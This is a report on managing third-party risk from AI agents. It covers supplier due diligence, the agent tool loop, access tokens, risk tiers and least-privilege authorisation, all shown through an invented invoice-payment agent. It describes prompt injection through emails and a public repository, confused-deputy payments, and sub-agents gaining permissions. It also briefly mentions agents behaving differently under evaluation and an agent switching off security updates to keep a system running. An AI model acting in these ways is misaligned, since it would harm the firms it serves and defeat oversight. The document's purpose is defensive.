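# Third-party risk and AI agents: permissions, tools, credentials, logs and kill switches before deployment

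## What third-party risk management is and what an AI agent does

Third-party risk management is the process by which a firm assesses, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves its outside suppliers, such as payroll bureaus, cloud hosts and call centres. The firm mostly needs to know who can see its data, how well the supplier guards it, and what happens if the supplier loses it or goes bust. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using other software. An agent from an outside supplier handles the firm's data much as a payroll bureau does, but it also uses access the firm gave it to send messages, edit records and sometimes move money in live systems.

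### The supplier lifecycle

Banks document this process unusually well because their regulators expect them to. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies in June 2023, divides it into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. The agencies proposed a less detailed replacement in September 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) summarises. Firms in other industries tend to follow roughly the same order, with less documentation.

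During planning, before the firm has chosen a supplier, staff work out what they want from the arrangement, which systems and confidential information an outsider would have access to, and how they would keep operating if the supplier failed. In due diligence, the firm investigates a particular company's finances, legal record, security programme, incident reporting and reliance on subcontractors. A supplier's own supplier is a fourth party, and the firm usually has no contract with it. The firm then turns the findings into obligations in its contract with the supplier. The contract can give the firm a right to audit, set when and how the supplier must disclose a breach, and require notice before the supplier uses a new subcontractor.

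The firm monitors the supplier for as long as the relationship lasts. When it ends, the supplier returns or destroys the firm's data, and the firm withdraws the supplier's access and disconnects the two companies' systems. These steps should be more thorough for suppliers that could do more harm, so a payment processor needs more oversight than a stationery supplier. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*, a guide for small banks, allows for this difference at every stage.

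Most of the day-to-day work relies on documents. During due diligence, the firm sends the supplier a questionnaire, sometimes with hundreds of questions, asking whether it encrypts stored data, whether it vets staff and when it last restored a system from backup. The supplier usually also provides a security audit report. In the US this is often a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an independent auditor describes the supplier's controls and gives an opinion on them. The report is better evidence than the supplier's own answers, but only for what the auditor examined, and the Federal Reserve guidance suggests that banks consider whether its scope fits the service they are buying. About once a year, the firm asks for new answers and a new report and compares them with the previous ones.

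These documents describe a supplier on a given date or over a past period, which worked better when suppliers changed slowly. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), four industry groups reported, after a roundtable with banks, technology companies and regulators, that point-in-time checks have become less effective on their own. The groups have an interest in this finding, because they want examiners to put less weight on exhaustive paperwork before a launch. Still, it is hard to dispute that a supplier can change its subcontractors or software the week after a yearly review.

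### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent as an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. It contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use. An agent's model also produces text, but other software treats some of that text as a request and carries it out.

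An application programming interface, or API, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. An accounts system might accept a request to show purchase order 4471 or to mark an invoice as paid. A tool is a function the agent can call. Many tools wrap an API and add a name, a plain-language description and a list of required inputs. The model chooses a tool based on those descriptions. A write action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as by updating a record, making a payment or sending a message.

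The request to the accounts system has to carry a credential, a secret that proves who is calling. For agents this is commonly an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard for such tokens, defines an access token as a string that stands for a particular set of permissions (its scope) and a particular lifetime. It gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo site. Under the older method, she gave the printing service her password. The service could then do anything she could, with no time limit, and she could lock it out only by changing the password, which also locked out every other service she had given it to.

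When the printing service uses a token, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, reads the list of requested permissions on a page called the consent screen, and clicks to approve. The server then issues the token to the printing service, which never receives her password. The photo site checks the token each time the service requests a picture.

Agents can connect to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port because a single standard replaces a separate connector for every pairing of agent and system. A tool provider runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools and executes them on request. Any agent that supports the standard can use them once it has the right access. Under the MCP specification for tools, the model can find and call tools by itself, and the list of available tools may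 change over time.

Use of the standard is wide and growing. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the July 2026 version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. That number is a poor guide to how many firms run agents, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. The announcement also includes a more useful figure from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries Honeycomb handles each month.

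### One turn of the loop

The invoice agent in this report is an invented example, as are the firm that bought it and the firm's suppliers. The agent reads emails from suppliers, checks each invoice against the firm's purchase orders, looks up suppliers on the web, and can release up to 40 payments an hour of up to £5,000 each, or £200,000 an hour at most. The company that sells the agent, the agent vendor, rents its model from a model provider, so the provider is the firm's fourth party.

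The set-up is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners work through a scenario in which an agent handles procurement approvals and vendor communications, with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a firm that uses an agent to pay its bills is already going against their advice.

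*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The same basic loop applies to other agents. Suppose an email arrives with an invoice for £3,180.

1. The vendor's software assembles a prompt, the text that goes to the model. It contains standing instructions (match each invoice to a purchase order, pay if the two agree), the list of available tools, and the email.
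2. The model provider runs the model on that prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the purchase-order tool, with the number 4471 as input.
3. The vendor's software makes the call. It attaches the access token the firm approved and sends the request to the API of the purchase-order system, which checks the token and returns the order.
4. The software appends the order to the prompt and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model.
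5. The model requests a web search on the supplier, and after that a payment. Each request goes round by the same path. When the model returns a message with no tool call in it ("Paid invoice 2093, £3,180"), the loop stops.

Bolin counts everything from the opening request to the closing message as one turn, and a turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. The model generated the sequence of look-up, search and payment itself, without anyone at the firm or the vendor writing it down. On another day it might skip the search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that even prompts that appear identical can lead to different actions.

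The model produces a text request for a payment but has no direct access to the bank. Ordinary software handles the request and can check, delay, record or refuse it before any money moves. Most of the controls a firm can ask for apply at this step. The agent's closing message only describes the work, and the £3,180 has already left the account by the time anyone reads it.

The prompt grows as the agent works, and the software sends all of it to the model again on every pass. Once the agent has read an email containing a supplier's bank details, the software may send those details to the model provider dozens of times in one job. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex session nears that limit, Bolin explains, the software replaces the earlier material with a shorter stand-in. Late in a long run, an invoice agent built the same way could be paying bills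 based on a condensed version of the emails. The firm's instructions and the supplier's email also reach the model in the same prompt, so the model can treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are known as prompt injection.

### Four ways an outside agent gets in

The firm buys the invoice agent as a product, the purchasing department knows the vendor's name, and the lifecycle starts with planning, as it should. Other agents skip some lifecycle stages.

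A supplier that the firm approved years ago may add an agent to software the firm already runs, and an administrator can then switch it on from a settings page. The firm buys nothing new, so nothing prompts it to send another questionnaire. The answers on file describe the earlier product, which, for example, stored documents but could not send them to anyone. A well-drafted contract requires the supplier to announce significant changes. Without that clause, the firm may not learn about the agent until the next yearly review, and then only if the reviewer asks about new features.

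An employee can also connect an outside agent in about a minute, through a consent screen. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI office suite. The Hacker News (2026) quotes both companies' bulletins. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. By Context.ai's account, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have let that approval give broad access to the company's Google Workspace, including email and documents. An attacker who had broken into Context.ai appears to have used a stolen token to enter the Workspace. The attacker then took over the employee's account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems and the credentials of what Vercel called a limited subset of customers.

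Context.ai had an obvious reason to emphasise Vercel's settings. In its own statement, in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel emphasises a wider compromise of the tool's Google connection, potentially affecting hundreds of users across many organisations. Both accounts can be true. As far as anyone has reported, no AI model misbehaved; a thief used a token, as has happened with ordinary software for years. For supplier management, the main problem is that the token existed at all. Questionnaires go only to suppliers on the list, and one click created a supplier with no purchase order and no contract with Vercel. The Federal Reserve guidance does not bind a company like Vercel, but its definition would cover this case, because a third-party relationship may exist without a contract or any payment.

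Finally, the firm's engineers can build the agent themselves, using a model rented through an API and tools published by other companies. An agent built in-house still has suppliers to assess. The model provider becomes a third party instead of a fourth party, and every outside MCP server adds another supplier. The firm also takes over the work an agent vendor would have done, from writing the loop to looking after the tokens, and has to negotiate with the model provider directly. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors found that even banks frequently lack the bargaining power to get the information, audit rights or contract terms they want from dominant suppliers of cloud computing and AI.

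## How agents change the risk assessment

A conventional supplier assessment mostly measures how well the supplier guards data. The vendor of the invoice agent could do very well on one without the firm learning whether the agent will pay a forged invoice. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *When Agentic AI Becomes Your Riskiest Third Party* also argues that conventional assessments fall short. It says that firms usually rank suppliers by the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the service, and that the standard security questionnaires based on this ranking are insufficient for agents.

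Asking the vendor better questions would only partly fix this. The vendor can describe what its product is able to do, but it can't fully describe what the agent is allowed to do at a given firm, because that depends on which mailboxes, records and payment rights the firm's own administrator gave it. The assessor therefore has to inspect the firm's settings as well as the vendor's paperwork, a step that is unusual in a supplier review and easy to leave out.

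### Losses from actions

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists five kinds of harm from agents: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Questions about data protection mainly address data breaches, where IMDA points out that an agent can wrongly change sensitive data as well as leak it.

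Many of these harms can happen without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible. It might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The invoice agent could pay the same bill twice because the supplier attached it again to a reminder. It could also use a wrong figure early in a job and carry the error through every later step, and the agent may complete many steps before anyone checks its work.

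The firm can put a ceiling on the direct loss before the agent goes live:

maximum direct loss = payments per hour × largest payment × hours until someone stops the agent

The invoice agent's limits (40 × £5,000) allow it to pay out £200,000 an hour. If something goes wrong at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later, the agent could pay out up to £12.4 million, or the account balance if that is lower.

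This figure is a worst case. It overstates the likely loss, because most faults would misdirect only a few payments and the bank might recover some of them. The figure holds only if the payment system enforces both limits. Telling the model in its prompt never to pay more than £5,000 isn't enough, since it may fail to follow the instruction. The formula also covers only payments that the agent makes itself. If the agent can edit suppliers' bank details, the firm's staff could spend the next month paying a thief, and the formula would leave out those losses.

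If the firm removes the payment tool, the agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and writes a report for a clerk. The direct payment loss falls to zero, but data can still leak. The agent reads confidential emails and bank details, and each web search sends text to an outside company. Someone who obtained a list of unpaid invoices could use it to write convincing fake ones.

Many questionnaires now include a yes-or-no question about whether the product uses AI. The answer is yes for an agent that can pay out £200,000 an hour, for one that can pay out nothing, and for an accounts package whose only AI is a spam filter. IANS's *How Banking CISOs are Getting Ahead of Third-Party Risk in 2026* (2026), which draws on nearly 290 conversations between an advisory firm and banks' security leaders, recommends replacing these checkboxes with scenario questions, such as what happens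 to the bank's data if the supplier retrains its model. For an agent with write access, a useful question would be how much damage it could do in an hour and which system would prevent it from doing more.

### Behaviour that varies and changes

An assessor can test ordinary accounting software by entering an invoice and checking the result, and can reasonably expect the same result next week. An agent may take different steps each time it processes the same invoice, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed again, and the firm needs to run many trials.

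A firm may need to test a payment agent on more invoices than it expects. Suppose it runs the agent on 300 old invoices and finds no mistakes. A common statistical rule of thumb divides three by the number of clean trials to get the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which here is 1%. At 40 payments an hour, a 1% error rate would mean a wrong payment every two and a half hours on average. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 clean trials.

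The rule also depends on the test invoices resembling the live ones. Fraudsters write invoices that don't look like last year's, so the firm should include some hostile examples of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation, so a good result could partly reflect the test conditions.

These results apply to one version of the agent. When the model provider updates its model, or the vendor moves to a cheaper one, the 300 test results describe a version the firm no longer uses. Conventional suppliers also update their software, but their engineers can usually say which functions they changed. Nobody, including the company that trained it, can fully list how a new model will behave differently from the old one. The latest version of IMDA's framework adds advice on managing changes, because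 small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. A buyer therefore needs to get notice of model changes and rerun the tests before the new version handles live payments. If the vendor can't offer notice, the firm could run a small set of test invoices every week and check whether the results change.

### Access that grows after the review

In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation checks its procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then breaks into a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step.

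Access usually grows for sensible reasons. In its third month, the invoice agent can't find some contracts, so an administrator lets it read a shared drive. In the fifth month, the clerks are tired of retyping new addresses, so the administrator lets it update supplier records. Each change takes a few minutes and saves people work. Together, the changes turn an agent with a £200,000 hourly ceiling into one that can redirect payments made by others, and again there is no purchase to prompt a new assessment.

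IANS suggests reviewing high-risk suppliers more often, and Infosecurity Magazine suggests feeding records of agents' activity into continuous monitoring. Both would help, but a quarterly review could still miss a change for nearly three months. It seems better for the assessor to review an agent again whenever it gets a new tool, its first write permission, access to a wider set of records or a higher payment limit. The firm controls most of these settings, so it can enforce this rule without the vendor's cooperation.

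### A longer chain of suppliers

The invoice agent depends on its vendor, the vendor's model provider and a search company that receives its queries. Another business may run the MCP server for the purchase-order system. A failure at any of these companies can affect what the agent does in the firm's accounts.

Most of these companies publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. It covers eight safety-related items for each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, which matter because a model provider's tests can't cover the tools and instructions that an agent vendor adds later. According to the index's website, 23 of the 30 had no information on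 third-party testing. These figures describe what a buyer can learn before negotiating, and a large customer might get more under a confidentiality agreement.

The website also describes how responsibility spreads along the chain until no single company clearly bears it. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill, the agent vendor can blame the model, the model provider can blame the vendor's instructions, and both can point out that the firm gave the agent access to the bank.

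A buyer may not know which companies are in the chain. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, reviewed 2,400 business software providers for its *2026 Privacy and AI Trends Report* (2026). Of the providers that prominently advertised AI, 63.6% disclosed no outside AI subprocessor (a company that handles customers' data on the supplier's behalf) in their legal documents, according to VentureBeat (2026). Some of them may run their own models and have nothing to disclose, but that probably isn't the usual explanation for agents, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. IANS recommends asking suppliers for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other AI components in a product, because a standard audit report won't reveal an embedded model from another company.

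The dependence on three model families also creates a shared risk that supplier-by-supplier assessment does not show. A firm with agents from five vendors may think it has spread its risk, but if all five run on the same model, an outage or a bad update at the model provider would hit them all on the same day.

### How many firms look

*The End of Human-Speed Security*, a report by Snyk, provides the closest survey evidence on AI inside products that firms have already approved. Snyk surveyed 515 security leaders and specialists between December 2025 and January 2026, more than half of them in the United States. It found that 66% of organisations have an approval process for new AI features, but 27% of leaders said their organisation uses a "rubber-stamp" approach, in which vendors can turn on new AI features with minimal internal review. The real share may be higher, because people rarely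 admit to rubber-stamping. However, Snyk sells security software and benefits from alarming numbers, and the question covered AI features in general, from text summaries to agents that move money.

Ncontracts (2026), which sells software for managing suppliers, surveyed 173 people in financial services for *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026*. Of their institutions, 72% were only partially aware of which suppliers use AI, and another 16% had not assessed it. About half collected documents from suppliers on their use of AI, up from 36% a year earlier. Again, the questions were about AI in general, and neither survey gives the share of firms that assess agents inside approved products. Since most of these institutions can't fully say which suppliers use AI, few are likely to have a good list of agents.

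The same survey suggests that the reason is limited staff. In 63% of the programmes, one or two full-time employees do the work, and about half of the programmes cover more than 300 suppliers. One person dividing a working year equally among 300 suppliers would have less than a day for each. A firm in that position cannot review every product containing AI in detail, so it needs a quick way to find the few that warrant a week of review.

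### Sorting agents into tiers

An assessor can sort agents by risk mostly by asking four questions. These overlap heavily with the factors IMDA lists for judging how likely an agent is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

1. What can the agent reach? The answer should name the systems and data, and should note any source, such as email or the web, where outsiders can write text that the agent will read.
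2. Can it write, or only read?
3. Can the firm undo the action? An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but nobody can make a customer unread an email. Signing a contract or releasing a payment creates consequences outside the firm's systems.
4. Which write actions run without a person approving that particular action?

The assessor rates each tool separately. A tool that only reads non-confidential data goes in the low tier. A tool that reads confidential data, or can make changes that the firm can fully undo, goes in the medium tier. A tool that can make changes the firm can't reliably undo goes in the high tier if a person approves each change, and in the top tier if nobody does. The agent takes the tier of its riskiest tool. The assessor should then check combinations of tools, because a tool that reads confidential email and a tool that searches the web are each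 fairly harmless alone, but together they can send the email's contents outside the firm.

Published schemes classify agents differently. Infosecurity Magazine proposes three tiers: agents that only read, agents that suggest actions for a person to approve, and agents that act by themselves. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has four levels, called scopes: read-only agents, agents that need approval for every change, agents that act alone once a person has started them, and agents that start themselves. AWS's guidance for the public sector places a system in scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific action.

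The table applies these schemes to four versions of the invoice agent. All four would get a "yes" on the one-line AI question.

| Version of the invoice agent | Most it can pay in an hour without approval | Tier under the four questions | AWS scope | Infosecurity Magazine tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices and writes a report | £0 | Medium | 1 | A |
| Prepares payments, and a clerk approves each one | £0 | High | 2 | B |
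| Pays by itself after a clerk starts the batch | £200,000 | Top | 3 | C |
| Pays by itself whenever an invoice arrives | £200,000 | Top | 4 | C |

The zero in the second row relies on the clerk. A clerk who approves everything without reading it could release the full £200,000.

AWS usefully distinguishes agency, meaning what an agent has permission to do, from autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person. But its four scopes raise both together, so they fit some agents poorly. The last version of the invoice agent has only a handful of tools, but because it starts itself, it falls in scope 4 alongside agents with comprehensive access to many systems. The scopes also don't account for whether anyone can undo an action. An agent that pays suppliers would be in scope 3, the same scope as AWS's example of an agent that books a meeting in a shared calendar. Infosecurity Magazine's tiers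 have the same weakness, and the magazine describes read-only agents as secure even though they can leak data.

Dayos, a business software company featured in IMDA's framework, rates the risk of each type of action instead of rating the agent as a whole. Before it put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

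This is the most practical of the published schemes, since one agent can be safe for some jobs and dangerous for others. A strict reading would probably bar the invoice agent from releasing payments at all. The scoring still needs scrutiny, because Dayos puts password resets in the lowest tier as fully reversible. If a reset goes to an impostor, an engineer can reset the password again but cannot undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The IMDA case also gives no error rates, so it shows how a company can set up tiers but not how well they worked.

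### Whether the risk is new

Some security writers think the attention to agents is misplaced. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. According to the consultancy Centric Consulting, that access comes from firms copying permissions from one employee to the next, people keeping their old access when they change jobs, and someone sharing a folder "temporarily" and forgetting about it. For years this did limited damage because nobody went looking for the exposed files, but an agent searches everything it can open and puts the contents in a summary.

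This is largely true, and the Vercel breach is a good example. The £200,000 ceiling depends entirely on the permissions and limits the firm set, so a better model wouldn't lower it. Official guidance mostly agrees in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, and IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar. IANS likewise advises banks against building a separate AI governance programme, because it would need its own staff and upkeep.

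But suppose the firm removes all unnecessary access. The invoice agent can now read only one mailbox and one set of purchase orders, and pay approved suppliers up to £5,000. It can still misread an invoice, or follow an instruction that a fraudster hid in an email, and send £5,000 to the wrong supplier without exceeding its permissions. An access review would find nothing to correct. The inheritance argument also barely covers a model update that changes how the agent handles disputed bills, or a model provider that the firm has never heard of.

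Human clerks with the same access can also be fooled, and firms have managed that risk for centuries, so many of the remedies for agents resemble those for clerks. But a trick that fools one agent might fool agents at forty firms if they all run on the same model, which would be unlikely with forty clerks. An agent's judgement can also change suddenly when an outside company releases a new version of the model.

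Agents mostly lead to familiar kinds of loss, but some of the causes are new and won't show up in an access review. Removing access that the agent doesn't need is still the right starting point for a firm with limited time, because it takes little work and reduces the damage from every cause, including those nobody has thought of. The firm can then spend its testing time on the access that remains.

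## What the agent is permitted to do, and on whose authority

A firm has to know where an agent's access comes from before it can remove the access the agent doesn't need. The invoice agent might enter the purchase-order system with a clerk's token or through an account the firm created for the agent. The choice affects how far a mistake can spread and who can cause one. Either way, the firm should aim for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

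### Borrowed access and the agent's own account

An agent with a clerk's token can access whatever the clerk can, within the token's scope. The firm doesn't have to create a separate account for the agent, but a mistake can affect anything the clerk has access to, and the firm may never have checked what that includes. If the finance director connects the same agent, the same mistake could affect payroll.

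Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give an example from GitHub, where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. A programmer connects a coding assistant with an older, broad type of access token. This lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. The task doesn't require the rest of the access, but an attacker can use it. In one reported case, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

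A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But the programmer's next request might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. Someone who has to create a new token for each job will probably give up and create a broad one.

The firm can instead give the agent its own account. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that each agent should have a separate identity rather than impersonate a user, and should act only on authority delegated by a person or another agent. With its own account, the invoice agent has the same permissions whoever starts it, so the finance director can't accidentally give it access to payroll. The firm can see the agent's permissions in one place and remove them without locking out a clerk.

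The drawback of a shared agent is that it needs enough access for everyone's work. If ten clerks each look after different suppliers, the agent's account has to cover all the suppliers, and any clerk can ask the agent about any of them.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a warehouse worker can see delivery notes but can't release payments. The invoice agent can release them, using its own account.

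1. The worker messages the agent that a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, and asks it to pay invoice 2101 today.
2. The vendor's software confirms that the message comes from a real employee.
3. The model has a payment tool and a plausible request, so it returns a tool call for a payment of £4,200.
4. The vendor's software attaches the agent's token and sends the call to the payment system.
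5. The payment system finds a valid token with permission to pay approved suppliers up to £5,000, and releases the money.

Every check worked as designed, but someone with no right to make payments has made one. The payment system had no information about who asked for it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, because the deputy has real authority and uses it for someone who has none. The term predates AI agents. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which covers the same failure in agent software, cites a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy.

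An agent can let a worker get around access limits even when the worker is honest and no money moves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it needs the database for administrative work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking another agent that has it to act on its behalf. An accounts clerk told by the warehouse to make a payment would probably ask why, but developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The request for an agent to act can also come from text in a supplier's email, which makes many prompt injections a form of confused deputy.

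With borrowed access, the agent would have presented the warehouse worker's token, and the payment system would have refused it. The agent's own account prevents the finance director from lending it too much access. A firm needs both protections at once.

### The overlap rule

Checking three things for every action gives the firm both:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

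The symbol ∩ means overlap, so an action goes ahead only if all three allow it. Ibrahim and Li ask for much the same, with each action checked against the agent's identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment.

Suppose a clerk who may release payments of up to £10,000 starts the agent on invoice 2093, for £3,180. The agent may pay any approved supplier up to £5,000. The clerk's authority, the agent's permissions and the job together allow only one payment, of £3,180 to the supplier on that order. The clerk's higher limit doesn't raise the agent's, and the agent may not pay other suppliers as part of this job. If a warehouse worker with no authority to release payments makes the same request, the agent may not pay anything.

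The payment system can apply the rule only if each request identifies both the agent and the person it is acting for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found that the last service in the chain can often identify only the credential holder.

The rule is hard to apply when there is no user. An agent that starts whenever an invoice arrives can't treat the sender as the user, since a supplier has no right to pay itself from the firm's account. If the firm drops the user from the rule, the agent's own permissions are the only limit on who can trigger a payment. It seems better to name a member of staff, such as the head of accounts payable, whose authority the agent uses for these jobs, and to renew the delegation when that person changes role.

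The rule can also be too strict. People often use a deputy because the deputy can do something they can't, as when a bank teller opens the till for a customer. The warehouse worker may have a good reason to ask whether the firm has paid an invoice, but no reason to see the bank account. The firm can give the worker permission to use a small tool that takes an invoice number and returns "paid" or "unpaid".

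### Five levels of permission

The hardest part of the rule to write down is what the task needs. Ordinary token scopes are too coarse to specify it. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. Surapani and colleagues likewise object that a scope for reading files doesn't specify which documents, for what purpose or how many times. They set out five levels at which a firm can limit an agent, and the table applies them to the invoice agent.

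| Level | Setting for the invoice agent | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent can read the mailbox, look up orders, search the web and request payments. It has no tool for editing supplier records. | Redirecting payments that staff make |
| Single call | A payment call works only after the agent has fetched a matching order in the same job. | Paying an invoice that has no order |
| Arguments (the values in the call) | The payee must be the account on file for that supplier. The amount can't exceed £5,000 or the unpaid part of the order. | Paying a stranger, overpaying, or paying an order twice |
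| Data returned | The order look-up returns the supplier, amount and status, without bank details. | Leaking bank details from the order system |
| Sub-agents (agents that this agent starts) | A sub-agent that reads invoices gets no payment tool, and all of them share the limit of 40 payments an hour. | Gaining access or volume by passing work on |

For this agent, the argument level is probably the most useful. If a fraudster copied a real order number onto a forged invoice, the firm would just pay the real supplier. The agent could still pay out up to £200,000 an hour, but a typical mistake would now be paying a genuine supplier too early, which a phone call can often fix. The protection works only if nobody tampers with the supplier records.

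Permissions are easy to lose track of when agents pass work to each other. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. The agent reads a message asking for a payment and passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The sub-agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The design in *DelegateGuard* (2026) would block this, because a sub-agent can lose permissions but never gain one that its parent lacked, and software outside the model decides what is allowed.

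Giving each sub-agent its own limit also raises the combined limit. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents, each permitted to make one purchase, will make two. Five payment sub-agents with separate limits of £200,000 an hour could together pay out £1 million an hour.

The firm must also decide where to enforce each limit. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a decision, while a check close to the payment system is harder to get around but may have no information about the task. When the agent comes from a vendor, the check near the model usually runs in the vendor's software. The firm should therefore put the payee and amount checks in its own payment system, where a fault at the vendor can't switch them off.

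### Permissions by role or by task

Most firms give access by role. Everyone in accounts payable, for example, gets the same permissions, which cover anything the job might involve. An agent with that role holds all of them even while it reads a single invoice. This excess access is rarely anyone's error. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) explains that permissions are broad and change slowly, while agents' assignments are narrow and can change every hour. An agent can therefore act outside its assignment without breaking any rule the system enforces.

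Firms grant people access by role because reissuing it for every task would take too much staff time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could read it and work out the permissions in well under a second. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 synthetic work requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 requests to predict the permissions and tested it on the other 100.

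The baseline was the exposure from an agent that always holds all 15 permissions, with the most dangerous ones counting three times as much as the least dangerous. Limiting each department to its role's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

That measure favors strict systems because it also gives credit for removing permissions that the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100% but could do no work. With role limits and task predictions combined, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so they would have failed or waited for a person. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and precision should be at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten granted permissions are ones the task needs. No setting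 met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model.

These results come from one researcher and a small set of synthetic tasks, all of them legitimate. Noyan expects the model to grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description, but has not yet tested that. The finding that role limits leave most of the exposure in place seems more solid, since it follows from how broad roles are.

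If the same error rate applied to the invoice agent at full speed, about nine of its 40 jobs an hour would stall. But this agent doesn't need predicted permissions, because its jobs are nearly identical and the firm's staff can write the permission set once by hand. Predicted permissions are more useful for a general office assistant, whose next job could be anything, but errors would also disrupt its work more.

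Noyan found that much of the remaining excess came from a few broad permissions. Reading the database made up 34% of it by weight, partly because that permission covers both harmless and sensitive records. Noyan concluded that splitting such permissions would help more than a better model. In a proof of concept, a simple list of approved recipients for external email cut the share of tasks left short from 21% to 18%. Both findings support setting limits on arguments and data as well as on tools.

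### One check at the start or a check at every call

Noyan's system decides once, before the job begins, which tools and credentials the agent gets. This is a strong protection where it works, since nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received. However, the invoice agent finds the payee and amount only when it opens the email, so the firm can use a check at the start to grant or withhold the payment tool, but not to assess a particular payment of £3,180. To assess individual payments, the firm needs a check at every call, before the payment system acts on it.

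A permission check made at the start of a task can also go out of date. If the clerk who started a batch loses the right to make payments at eleven, an agent checked only at the start could still be paying on the clerk's authority at three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change.

Part of Noyan's experiment shows how a start-up check can block legitimate work. Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination, such as reading an uploaded file and contacting outside websites, so Noyan wrote rules that remove one of the pair. To simulate a failure of the task predictions, he applied the rules to each department's full role. They blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data and analytics department. Only one of the 57 needed both permissions. A check during the job could refuse one permission only after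 the agent had used the other, which should avoid blocking nearly all of these tasks. Noyan recommends such a check but has not built one.

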